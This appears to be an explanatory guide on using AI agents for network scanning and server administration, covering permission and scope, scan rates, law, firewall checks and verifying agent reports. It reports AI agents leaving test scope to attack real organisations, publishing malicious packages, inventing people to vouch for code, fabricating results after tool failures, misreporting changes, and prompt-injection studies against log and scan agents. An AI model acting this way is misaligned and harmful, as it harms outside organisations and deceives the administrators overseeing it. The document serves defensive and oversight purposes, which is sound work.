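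These results don't show how the strongest agents would perform. Tian and colleagues used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and spent less than $8 on each run. Luna solves 17.3% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, about a quarter of what Opus 5.5 solves. The faults also arrived far faster than they would on most real systems. When a run had only five faults, one of the agents handled 16.7% of them from alert to repair, compared with none in the full test. A cheap model worked best when ordinary rules did much of the sorting, which is the more useful finding for an administrator on a small budget.

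### What a pass leaves unmeasured

Terminal-Bench grades an agent by copying the files it leaves behind into a separate environment and testing them there, which makes cheating harder. But an agent that deleted something unrelated during the task could still pass if the required files were correct.

A repair can also pass a benchmark's check without fixing the fault. Clark and colleagues point out that in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, repeatedly restarting programs clears the alert while the fault remains. SREGym avoids this by checking the system itself. Agents tested on it still repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their first diagnosis was wrong, depending on the agent and whether there were disturbances. Some noticed that the problem persisted and tried something else, while others applied a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. An administrator could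 therefore get a working server and a wrong explanation of the fault.

Research on security agents has much the same gap. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet ones with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. Task success doesn't show whether an agent stayed in scope or respected its permissions. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) finds that researchers measure nearly all progress by task success, and argues that this measure can't show whether an agent is fit for a paid penetration test.

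Tian and colleagues measured harm by comparing the disruption users experienced under each agent with a run in which nobody intervened. The best result was 22.6% less disruption than with no intervention, and the worst was 50.5% more. The agent with the worst result made almost no changes unrelated to the incident, so counting such changes would not have revealed the harm. For another agent, 34.9% of changes affected services outside the incident it was meant to fix.

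*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Ho, scores safety separately from success. Ho gave four small models 30 minutes on each of two simulated targets, a business website and a water-treatment plant. The first score is the share of known weaknesses the agent found. The second, availability, is the share of automatic checks, made every 20 seconds, in which the service still worked for a normal user. For the plant, the checks also covered whether chemical levels were safe. The third, risk management, is 1/(1 + L), where L is a weighted total of harmful events such as exposing personal data or making an unsafe change to the plant.

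At the water plant, Anthropic's Claude Haiku found 8 of the 10 weaknesses, far more than any other model, but the plant passed only 17% of its availability checks during that run. A test that counted only findings would have ranked Haiku first without measuring how it disrupted the plant. On the website, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 weaknesses and kept the service running throughout, but exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeat views. Google's Gemini Flash Lite exposed no records but also found no weaknesses, so a safety score means little without a success score.

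Each model had only one run on each target, which is too few to rank the models. Ho also chose the weights for harmful events by hand, and some of the resulting scores are odd. Runs with no recorded exposure or unsafe change scored 0.69 for risk management, although the formula gives 1 when L is zero. Haiku's unsafe change to the water plant lowered its score by only 0.08 from that level, while repeated views of personal data pushed the website scores almost to zero, a weighting few plant operators would choose.

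An administrator can measure availability without such weights before trusting an agent with a live server. The agent can work on a copy of the service while a separate program checks every few seconds whether an ordinary user could still log in and use it.

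## Permission and scope for a network scan

A network scan sends traffic to machines that may belong to other people, unlike practice on an administrator's own copy of a service, where an agent can harm only the copy. Someone therefore has to establish who owns the machines and what the agent may do to them before the scan starts.

### What to settle before the first probe

In the office example, the company owns its desktops and servers, but it may lease its printers, share the building's wireless network with other tenants and rent its web server from a cloud provider. The administrator who requests the scan can't consent for the tenants and may not have the authority to consent for the company. The cloud provider's terms may limit scanning. The addresses next to a rented server usually belong to other customers, so an agent should never guess the range to scan from the address of the machine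 it runs on.

A written permission can be short. For the office, it might look like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Whose machines are they? | The company's own desktops and servers, but not the leased printers or other tenants' devices |
| Who consents? | The head of IT, in writing, for this week only |
| Which addresses? | 10.1.1.0/24, except 10.1.1.20, which controls the door locks |
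| Which actions? | Connecting to ports 22, 23, 3389 and 5900, with no login attempts |
| How fast? | At most 50 probes a second, after 6 p.m. |
| When does it stop? | After ten minutes, or as soon as any service slows down |
| Whom to call? | The administrator on duty, by phone |

The rule for stopping a scan needs more thought with an agent than with a person. A person will probably stop scanning if colleagues complain that the phones have stopped working, but an agent may have no way to learn of the problem. A separate program can monitor the time and the network's services, and end the scan if it runs too long or a service fails.

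Researchers who scan the whole internet can't ask every owner first, so they limit what they do. In *Internet-wide scans*, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) promises never to exploit weaknesses, guess passwords or upload files, and lets owners opt out by email. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Whose packet is it anyway* describes RFC 9511, which explains how to show who sent a probe, helping administrators find the right person to contact. Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* that even harmless scans create noise for people who monitor networks for attacks. An opt-out also leaves the work to people who never asked for the scan, so it is a poor substitute for consent when the owner is easy to find.

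Some network owners consent in advance by publishing a disclosure policy, which tells outsiders what they may test and how to report what they find. The university in Lin and colleagues' study has one. If an agent will run the scan, somebody still needs to check that the policy covers it.

### Testing an address against the range

Software can enforce the permitted range with simple arithmetic. Härer's sample specification makes a good test case because, probably through a misprint, it pairs the range 10.1.1.0/24 with a machine outside it, at 10.11.1.24.

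A program can check whether the machine is in the range by converting each address a.b.c.d into a single number, a × 2^24 + b × 2^16 + c × 2^8 + d. The range's 256 addresses run from 167,837,952 to 167,838,207. The machine's number is 168,493,336, so it is outside the range.

Comparing addresses as text is risky. A check meant to allow only 10.1.x.x addresses would also allow 10.11.1.24 if it accepted anything beginning with "10.1".

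An agent that noticed the mismatch might also try to fix it by widening the range. The smallest standard range that contains both values is 10.0.0.0/12, which has 1,048,576 addresses, or 4,096 times as many as the administrator allowed. The agent should instead stop and ask which value is wrong.

Servers that the permission lists by name need the same test. The agent has to look up each server's address, which may lie outside the permitted range if, for example, the company has moved its website to a cloud provider. The program should therefore test the address just before each connection. It also has to be separate from the model, because a model that writes its own scripts can write one that omits the test.

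### How fast to scan

The permission in the table covers 255 addresses and 4 ports, or 1,020 probes, which take about 20 seconds at 50 probes per second. Nmap's default scan of the whole range sends 256,000 probes, which would take about 85 minutes at the same rate. A fast scanner can send all 256,000 in about a second, and nothing stops an agent from choosing that speed to finish sooner.

A heavy scan can disable a service by filling its network link. The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 672 bits on the link, counting the gap after it, so about 149,000 packets a second fill a 100-megabit link. A firewall may fail at a much lower rate. Many firewalls keep a table of the connections that pass through them, and a probe to a new address or port can add an entry. When the table is full, the firewall blocks new connections, including those from customers.

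Networks that use IPv6, the newer, much larger address system, have a similar weakness. When a packet arrives for an unfamiliar address, the router sends a query to the local network to find the machine that has it, and keeps the query pending for a while. Probes to thousands of empty addresses create thousands of pending queries, which can crowd out real ones. A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2011) thought that most networks couldn't absorb even 1,000 probes a second. Equipment has improved a lot since then, but an old router in a branch office may still be vulnerable.

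Scanning too fast also makes the results less reliable, because some probes get lost. Shadowserver's *Hello IPv6 Scanning World*, from a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, reports that packet loss may begin at 100,000 packets a second for IPv6 and 500,000 for IPv4. These figures come from a specialised system that scans the whole internet, so they are little help in judging how much traffic one office network can handle. On an unfamiliar network, it's safer to start slowly, measure how quickly an ordinary service responds, and stop scanning if the service slows down.

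### The agent that tried to index DN42

DN42 is a private network that volunteers run to practise the techniques behind the internet's main routes. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) recounts how, on 9 May 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators for help joining. Its user wanted it to "create an index of the network" by the following week, when its key for Amazon's cloud service would expire. Its instructions prevented it from writing code in the project's repository, so it asked the administrators to do the registration. They told it to read the guide and ask its owner for permission.

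The agent was asking about permission to write code, while the volunteers worried about being scanned. The volunteers don't object to every scan. According to Lan Tian, port scans are fairly common on DN42 and can help participants see how their networks look from outside, especially when someone has misconfigured a firewall. DN42's *Resource Allocations* policy page asks anyone planning a scan to announce it on the mailing list and offer an opt-out. The page describes these as rules of politeness that nobody can enforce technically, and there is no standard way to mark a network as off limits. The system therefore depends on people reading the rules and caring what their neighbours think, and an agent with a deadline may do neither.

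The agent planned to scan the network every hour, including fd00::/8, the block that contains DN42's IPv6 addresses. The /8 fixes 8 of an IPv6 address's 128 bits, so the block has 2^120 addresses, or about 1.3 × 10^36. At about 150 million probes a second, probing each address once would take about 2.8 × 10^20 years, some 20 billion times the age of the universe.

Even a single participant's network would have been too large to scan. DN42 typically gives a new member a /48, which has 2^80 addresses and would take about 255 million years to scan at the same speed. The typical IPv4 allocation is a /27, which has only 32 addresses.

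IPv6 networks can still be scanned. The Internet Society (2015) calculates that scanning one standard local network, a /64, would take about 584,555 years at a million probes a second, but it calls the idea that IPv6 is too big to scan a myth. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, likewise describes address scanning in its guidance as less feasible, not impossible. Scanners have to start from addresses they have reason to think are in use. Shadowserver keeps a list of such addresses and drops any that hasn't responded for 30 days. DN42 already collects data on which networks are active, so an agent that needed an index could have asked for that data first.

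The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and reported an Amazon bill of $6,531.30, which later fell to $1,894. DN42 participants fed the agent false information and tried to waste its paid network traffic, which may have added to the bill. But the operator had given the agent access to a cloud account without an effective spending limit. A simple calculation beforehand would also have shown that the scan could never finish. A scaffold could multiply addresses by ports before every scan and refuse to start if the result exceeds a set limit.

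A Hacker News commenter quoted a message in which the operator argued for a refund because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. But the operator was Amazon's customer, and an agent has no money to pay anyone.

### What the law covers

The main US law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). It makes it a crime to obtain information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The term covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice includes nearly every machine on the internet. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if it was for commercial gain.

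The U.S. Code defines "damage" and "loss" but not "access" or "without authorization", so it is unsettled whether a bare port scan is lawful. One can argue that it is, because a scan only checks whether a service will accept a connection, without logging in or getting past any barrier. The opposing argument is that the scanner still made another person's computer respond and obtained information from it. The strength of both arguments depends on the type of scan. A single request to port 22 is much easier to defend than a run of test scripts that collects software versions from every reachable machine.

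A scan fast enough to take down a web server could also count as causing "damage", which the law defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia found that a port scan and a speed test had caused no damage because they had not impaired the network. The decision helps people who scan carefully, but it doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and in 2001 Congress added a definition of "loss" that includes the cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. A victim can sue if the losses reach $5,000 in a year. An organisation could easily spend that much on specialists to investigate an unexplained scan, although it would still have to show that the scan broke the law.

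In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person neither has the right to control it nor has consent from someone who does. The Act doesn't mention port scans, and it's unclear whether checking for an open port shows an intent to secure access to anything, though trying a password clearly would. Section 3 covers acts that a person knows are unauthorised, if they intend to impair a computer's operation or are reckless about whether they will. A heavy scan of somebody else's fragile server could fall under section 3 even if the person only wanted a list of ports.

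In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. As Legal News reported, the research must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and mainly used to improve security. An index of a hobby network would probably fail the first condition, and a fast, unattended scan might fail the second. The policy doesn't affect civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes, and it doesn't bind other countries. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as passed in 1990, had no defence for research. An administrator with the owner's written consent doesn't need protection as a researcher.

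Neither law was written with agents in mind. The US definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies, government bodies and other entities, and there is no practical way to fine or imprison software. If an agent's scan breaks the law, responsibility has to fall on the person who gave the instruction, their employer or possibly a supplier.

Deciding which of them is responsible is hard because the offences depend on what a person intended or knew. An administrator who told an agent to scan 10.1.1.0/24 did not intend it to scan a neighbour's network, but one who told it to "scan everything you can reach", or who saw it leave the range and let it continue, would find that much harder to claim. An innocent intention may be a defence to a criminal charge, but the neighbour could still claim that the administrator was negligent. The written permission, the exact instruction and a log of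 the commands would be the best evidence of what the administrator meant.

### When agents assume they have permission

Mistakes about permission do much more harm when the agent's task is to break in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes Claude models entering the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. None of the prompts named the systems in scope.

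Each of the four models went outside the test for a different reason:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't find the secret, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it in four separate runs. In one run it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 targets, took neighbouring machines for those of other contestants, and broke into some of them. They belonged to unrelated organisations.
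- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outsider's machine.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used one system's credentials to enter a security company's database.

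In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The prompt had told the models they were in a sealed simulation, so they arguably had reason to treat whatever they found as part of it. Anthropic also thought that clearly stating what was in and out of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It now attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning (they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue) and recklessness (they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm). It also regrets making such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its main evidence was their written reasoning.

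To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Part of that gap must come from being asked, since nobody asked the model during the incident and it didn't address the issue in about a quarter of its actions. But the wording of the question can't explain why the model described the output as simulated 72% of the time.

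The evidence for recklessness comes from replays, in which researchers restarted the model from a point in the incident after editing what it had seen. When they added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

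Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Anthropic replayed its decision with four versions of the evidence:

| What the model saw | Only read pages or data | Made changes, tried to get past logins, or scanned | Total that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Added record showing a long-established business | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
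| Added notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Added note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Signs of missing authorisation made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. The percentages are consistent with about 48 replays per version. If the version with the operator's note had that many, a result of zero out of 48 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The replays also start from a history that the researchers edited, so the exact rates may not apply to ordinary work. The results still support writing the scope into the instructions, which takes almost no effort.

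Stating the scope once at the start of a long task may not be enough. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's runs from points near its harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 55% when one step came between them, and in 40% when three did. The real runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a scope that an administrator typed at the start could have very little influence by the end, even if the scaffold had kept the full text. A scaffold could repeat the scope before every step, but a program that rejects addresses outside the range doesn't depend on the model's attention.

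Agents also need permission to stop. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model stopped every time within four steps of losing its target. When the replay began later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten steps only 40% of the time. Before a scan, the administrator could tell the agent that "three machines did not answer" is a complete result, so it has less reason to look for another way to reach them.

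Newer models are less willing to take harmful actions, but still too willing to be relied on. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

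The two explanations of the incidents are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned, and the models' reasoning explains how much harm they did once the isolation failed. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. An agent that only lists open ports can do far less damage, but it can make Opus 4.7's mistake just as easily, by assuming a machine is in scope because it is reachable and has the right name.

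The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the intrusions, some of which dated from April. An operator can't count on affected organisations to report intrusions, so the operator has to monitor the agent's traffic.

### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

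Willison (2026) was not at all surprised by the outcome, because AISI had also disabled the model developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not reconsider soon enough.

Unlike Anthropic's prompts, AISI's prompt specified which networks were in and out of scope, but it did not explain how agents could use the public internet, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do there. Permission therefore needs to cover actions as well as networks. For example, an agent that may download a scanner from a public website also needs to be told that it may not create accounts there, post messages or contact anyone.

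In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without leaving the scope. Caldwell's tests had deliberately created that situation, and agents often left the scope there too. AISI also saw agents leave the scope in some runs where their instructions were correct, so the error doesn't explain every case.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on the fourth day, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, so they must have already settled who could stop the tests and how. Nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened. For its security tests, AISI is now adding controls on outbound traffic and live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions. It also requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

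## Checking what the agent reports about scans and firewalls

AISI learned from a network monitor, not from its agents, what the agents were doing. Routine reports such as "the firewall blocks the database" also need independent evidence, because an agent can misread a result, leave out part of it or describe a check it never ran. In Lin and colleagues' study, 45% of the reports from one version of ARTEMIS were invalid.

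### A database that the firewall doesn't block

Suppose an administrator runs a MongoDB database on their own server and asks an agent whether anyone on the internet can connect to it. MongoDB normally uses port 27017. The server has ufw, a common tool for managing firewall rules on Ubuntu. The database runs in a container, which packages a program with its own files and private network address. Docker, the program that runs the container, has published the database's port, so it passes connections from a port on the server to the container.

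If the agent starts with ufw's rules, it would probably answer that the firewall blocks the database, because ufw lists port 22 as the only port that accepts outside connections. The blog post *the dangers of ufw docker* (2014) describes the same situation. After a laptop connected to MongoDB through the server's public address, ufw still listed only port 22 as allowed.

The agent can also list the services listening on the server. By default, this list includes a Docker helper program that accepts connections to port 27017 on all the server's addresses. That is a reason to worry, but the list doesn't show what the firewall does with the traffic.

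Finally, the agent can try to connect to the port from outside the network, for example from a laptop on a mobile connection. The port responds, so the database is exposed.

Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that the views conflict because of the order in which Linux handles a packet. When a packet for port 27017 arrives, a Docker rule changes its destination to the container's private address, and Linux forwards it there. ufw put its block in the rules for traffic to the server itself, which Linux doesn't apply to forwarded packets, a result Docker describes as "effectively ignoring your firewall configuration".

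Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls publishing a container's ports "insecure by default". Unless the administrator specifies an address, Docker opens the port on all of the host's addresses, both IPv4 and IPv6. A database published this way may still require a password, but strangers can try to guess it.

| Written rules | Listening on the server | Probe from outside | Probable explanation |
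|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Yes, on every address | Open | Something bypasses the rules, such as a port that Docker has published |
| Block | Yes, on every address | Filtered | The firewall works, and the service depends on it |
| Allow | Yes, on every address | Filtered | Another firewall, such as the cloud provider's, blocks the port, or the probes got lost |
| Allow | No | Closed | The rule is left over from an old service and will expose whatever uses the port next |
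| Block | No | Open | The agent inspected the wrong machine, or another device answers at that address |

An administrator who checks only the written firewall rules will reach the wrong conclusion about whether the published database can be reached from outside. The list of services doesn't settle the question, because it looks the same whether or not the firewall protects the port. A probe from outside shows whether the port is reachable but not why, and the administrator needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

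One fix is to publish the port only on 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself. Another is to add a rule to DOCKER-USER, a list of firewall rules that run before Docker's own. Such a rule is easy to get wrong because Docker has already replaced the server's port number with the container's before the rule runs. If port 8080 on the server leads to port 80 in the container, a simple rule blocking port 8080 looks correct but doesn't stop traffic to the container.

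After any fix, the agent has to repeat the probe from outside, over both IPv4 and IPv6. Where it probes from also matters, because in Docker releases before 28.0.0, machines on the same network switch could reach ports published only on 127.0.0.1. A probe from across the internet could miss those ports.

### Common mistakes in reading a scan

An agent that runs on the server it is checking can scan from the wrong side of the firewall. When a server connects to its own public address, Linux keeps the traffic inside the machine, so it never passes through the cloud provider's firewall. The agent may then report a port as open when nobody outside can reach it. A scan from the office can mislead in the same way if the firewall has an exception for the office's address. A report should therefore state where the scan was run from.

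Agents can also take "filtered" to mean "absent". "No database found on port 27017" is the wrong summary of a filtered result, because a database may be running there and would become reachable if somebody loosened the firewall. In scans where an open port gives no response, Nmap uses the label "open|filtered" because it can't tell whether the port is open or filtered, so an agent that shortens the label to either word is guessing.

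A version label is weak evidence of a vulnerability. Linux distributions such as Debian often add a security fix to an old version of a program without adopting the new version number, so a fully patched server can display a version that looks vulnerable. Models have also had trouble with version numbers. *PentestAgent* (2024), which describes an early system for automated penetration testing, reports that the system's model was "not familiar with software versioning" and adds explanations and examples to its prompt. Version 2.4.10, for example, is newer than 2.4.9, although 4.10 is smaller than 4.9 as a decimal. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but they can't tell from a label whether somebody has patched the program.

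A service's version label may also be deliberately false. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes a defensive system whose decoy services imitate well-known insecure versions to attract attacking agents. An agent doing an authorised scan could report these decoys as real weaknesses.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents mistake planted evidence for real evidence. They hid fake passwords and keys in vulnerable web applications and let two agents attack them. ARTEX, an open-source attack framework running on a DeepSeek model, reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in none of its 80 tasks. The two agents had different instructions and different ways of reporting secrets, so the gap may not come from the models alone.

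When ARTEX did become suspicious, it was because of consistency checks. In one run, it noticed that a page returned the same secret for every request and that a connection to a closed port appeared to succeed. But doubting one item didn't always lead it to doubt others. In another run, ARTEX identified a leaked password as a decoy when the login failed, then reported a fake key from the same file as genuine.

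### When the report doesn't match the run

The simplest case to check is a scan that never happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated if the log contains no output from any tool and the answer still asserts a result from one. A program can check this without any built-in knowledge of networking. Checking is harder when the agent ran something other than what it describes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an incident in which an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not.

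False reports often start when a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents small tasks with files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool fail in each run. In 17.3% of the 2,100 runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for a small Llama model.

The kind of failure mattered more than the model. Runs ended in a false answer 38.3% of the time when a tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access. In most of the other access-refused runs, the agent reported that it couldn't get the data. In one example of partial data, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the correct figure was 48,750.

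"Fabricate" is a harsh word for what the agent did, because it added up the rows it had and saw no error message, but the effect on an administrator is the same. Scans often produce partial data. If a time limit stops a scan after 120 of 256 addresses, an agent may report on "the network" without mentioning that the other 136 were not scanned.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt, naming a failure status, cut the rate about tenfold. With little extra work, a scanning scaffold could mark every interrupted scan as failed and tell the model to report that status.

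Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that used ordinary code to recalculate totals and check whether the main values in an answer appeared in the tools' output. Together with a second model that reviewed the agent's steps after an error, the monitor reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so it was little better than chance. The code can't catch every error caused by missing data, because if the agent receives only half the rows, a correct total of those rows still passes the check.

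The best way to check a change an agent claims to have made is to look at the machine. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *LITMUS* for six models running in the agent program OpenClaw on Ubuntu. They gave each model 117 dangerous requests, repeating each request three times. The test system recorded the relevant parts of the operating system's state, such as whether the firewall was on, before and after each request. One judge model read the agent's final answer, and another compared the records.

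Zhang and colleagues use the term "execution hallucination" for a mismatch between what an agent says and what it did. The agent either claims to have done something when nothing changed or refuses a request after carrying it out. The combined rate was between 7.98% and 9.97%, depending on the model. Claims of work that hadn't happened accounted for 4.6 to 6.0 percentage points, and refusals of work already done accounted for 2.9 to 4.8 points. The combined rate was higher, at 10.8% to 14.0%, for requests that altered services or system settings.

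The true rates may be lower. When people relabelled 351 of the cases, they disagreed with the judge of the system's state in 1.99% of them and with the judge of the answer in 3.99%. Zhang and colleagues compare their result only with the first figure, but a mistake by either judge can create a false mismatch. In the worst case, such mistakes could account for about 6 of the 8 to 10 percentage points. The requests were also harmful, giving the agent a reason to refuse, so the rates may not apply to routine maintenance. Even a rate of 2% would mean one false statement in every 50 tasks, and the administrator couldn't identify it by reading the answers.

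### Instructions planted on scanned machines

A scanned machine's web pages and logs, like its service labels, can expose an agent to prompt injection. Whoever runs the machine also writes the pages, and visitors can write parts of the logs because a server usually records the web addresses and usernames they try.

Such text exists outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found about 15,300 injections among 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one in 78,000. It found another 3,300 on 1,757 hosts through Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet for reachable machines. Some website owners plant this text only to confuse or detect agents, but a report based on it can still be wrong.

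Four published tests cover work close to scanning and server administration:

- Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, sent a security agent to malicious web servers, using 14 variants of an attack ten times each.
- Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, had eight models investigate faults using cloud logs that contained planted commands. The test system intercepted every command.
- Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, had GPT-4o-mini classify and summarise log entries about attacks and recommend a response.
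- Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, gave three small models network tasks with tickets, alerts and logs, 80 of which contained an attack.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning | 128 of 140 (91.4%) | 0 of 140 with isolation and several filters |
| Shah | 0% to 86.2%, depending on the model | Under 2% for seven models and 30% for the eighth, when told to report and not to fix anything |
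| Pandey and Bhujang | 26.6% on average | 11.8% with labelled fields and a fixed set of answers |
| Shayoni and colleagues | 82.5% | 18% to 26% with safer prompts, 10% with a second model as judge, 0 of 240 with a check of approval records |

These rates can't be combined into a single estimate of risk. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review that found rates from 24% to 98%, warns against merging them because the studies differ in the agent, the route of attack and the defences. Many of the tested models are also old or small. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models and build scaffolds to resist injection. In Shah's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the planted commands in 160 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B ran most of them.

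The two perfect defences are less impressive than they look. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested their filters on the same 14 variants they had used to demonstrate the problem, and they call the protection fragile. The check in NetInjectBench blocks any major change that lacks a matching approval record, and the benchmark counts such changes as unsafe, so the design almost guarantees a score near zero. The check is still useful if attackers can't alter the approval records, because it kept every approved change working.

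Microsoft's filter for injections in incoming text detected one of Shah's 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. Recognising an attack also didn't make a model safe, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 72% of trials but in 19% ran a dangerous command other than the injected one.

Someone who reads only the agent's report can miss an attack that the report leaves out, and restricting what the agent can change doesn't prevent this. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, one type of planted text led the model to leave out or play down the attack in 96% of its summaries, and in 38% even with the strongest defence. Without a defence, none of these summaries explicitly labelled the attack harmless, so a program that searched for that label would not have flagged any of them. An administrator can't tell from the summary alone that an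 attack is missing, and has to check the log.

### Accepting a report

An administrator can catch most of these errors with a fixed routine:

1. **Keep the raw output.** The scaffold saves every command, its time, the address it ran from, its exit code and its complete output, in a place the agent can't change. The administrator rejects any claim that has no matching command.
2. **Check that the scan is complete.** Nmap normally ends with a line giving the number of addresses it scanned. If that line is missing, or gives 120 when the request covered 256, the scan is unfinished. A short program can also compare the open ports in the report with those in the output, in both directions, which catches omissions as well as inventions.
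3. **Include known answers.** The scan covers one port that the administrator knows is open and one that is closed. If either result is wrong, the rest can't be trusted.
4. **Use a second method.** For a firewall, this means comparing the rules, the listening services and a probe from outside. For a suspected vulnerability on the administrator's own server, it means looking up the installed package and its security fixes instead of relying on the version label. Having another model read the first one's report doesn't count, since it may repeat the same mistake.
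5. **Repeat a sample by hand.** The administrator picks entries at random, including ones where the agent found nothing, and tests them personally.

The sample size depends on how many errors the administrator can tolerate. If a tenth of the entries are wrong, 29 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because 1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95. But if a report on 1,020 ports contains a single error, 29 checks have less than a 3% chance of finding it. The administrator should therefore always test the most sensitive services, such as databases and remote logins, as well as the random sample. If a manual check contradicts the report, it's better to find the cause and repeat the scan than to correct only that line, since the same fault may have affected other entries.

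## How agents damage servers, and how to make changes reversible

Checking an agent's report comes too late if the agent has already broken the server. In an early example from 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, asked an agent to log in to his desktop computer. The agent logged in, then went on to upgrade the system and left the computer unable to start.

### The agent that kept going

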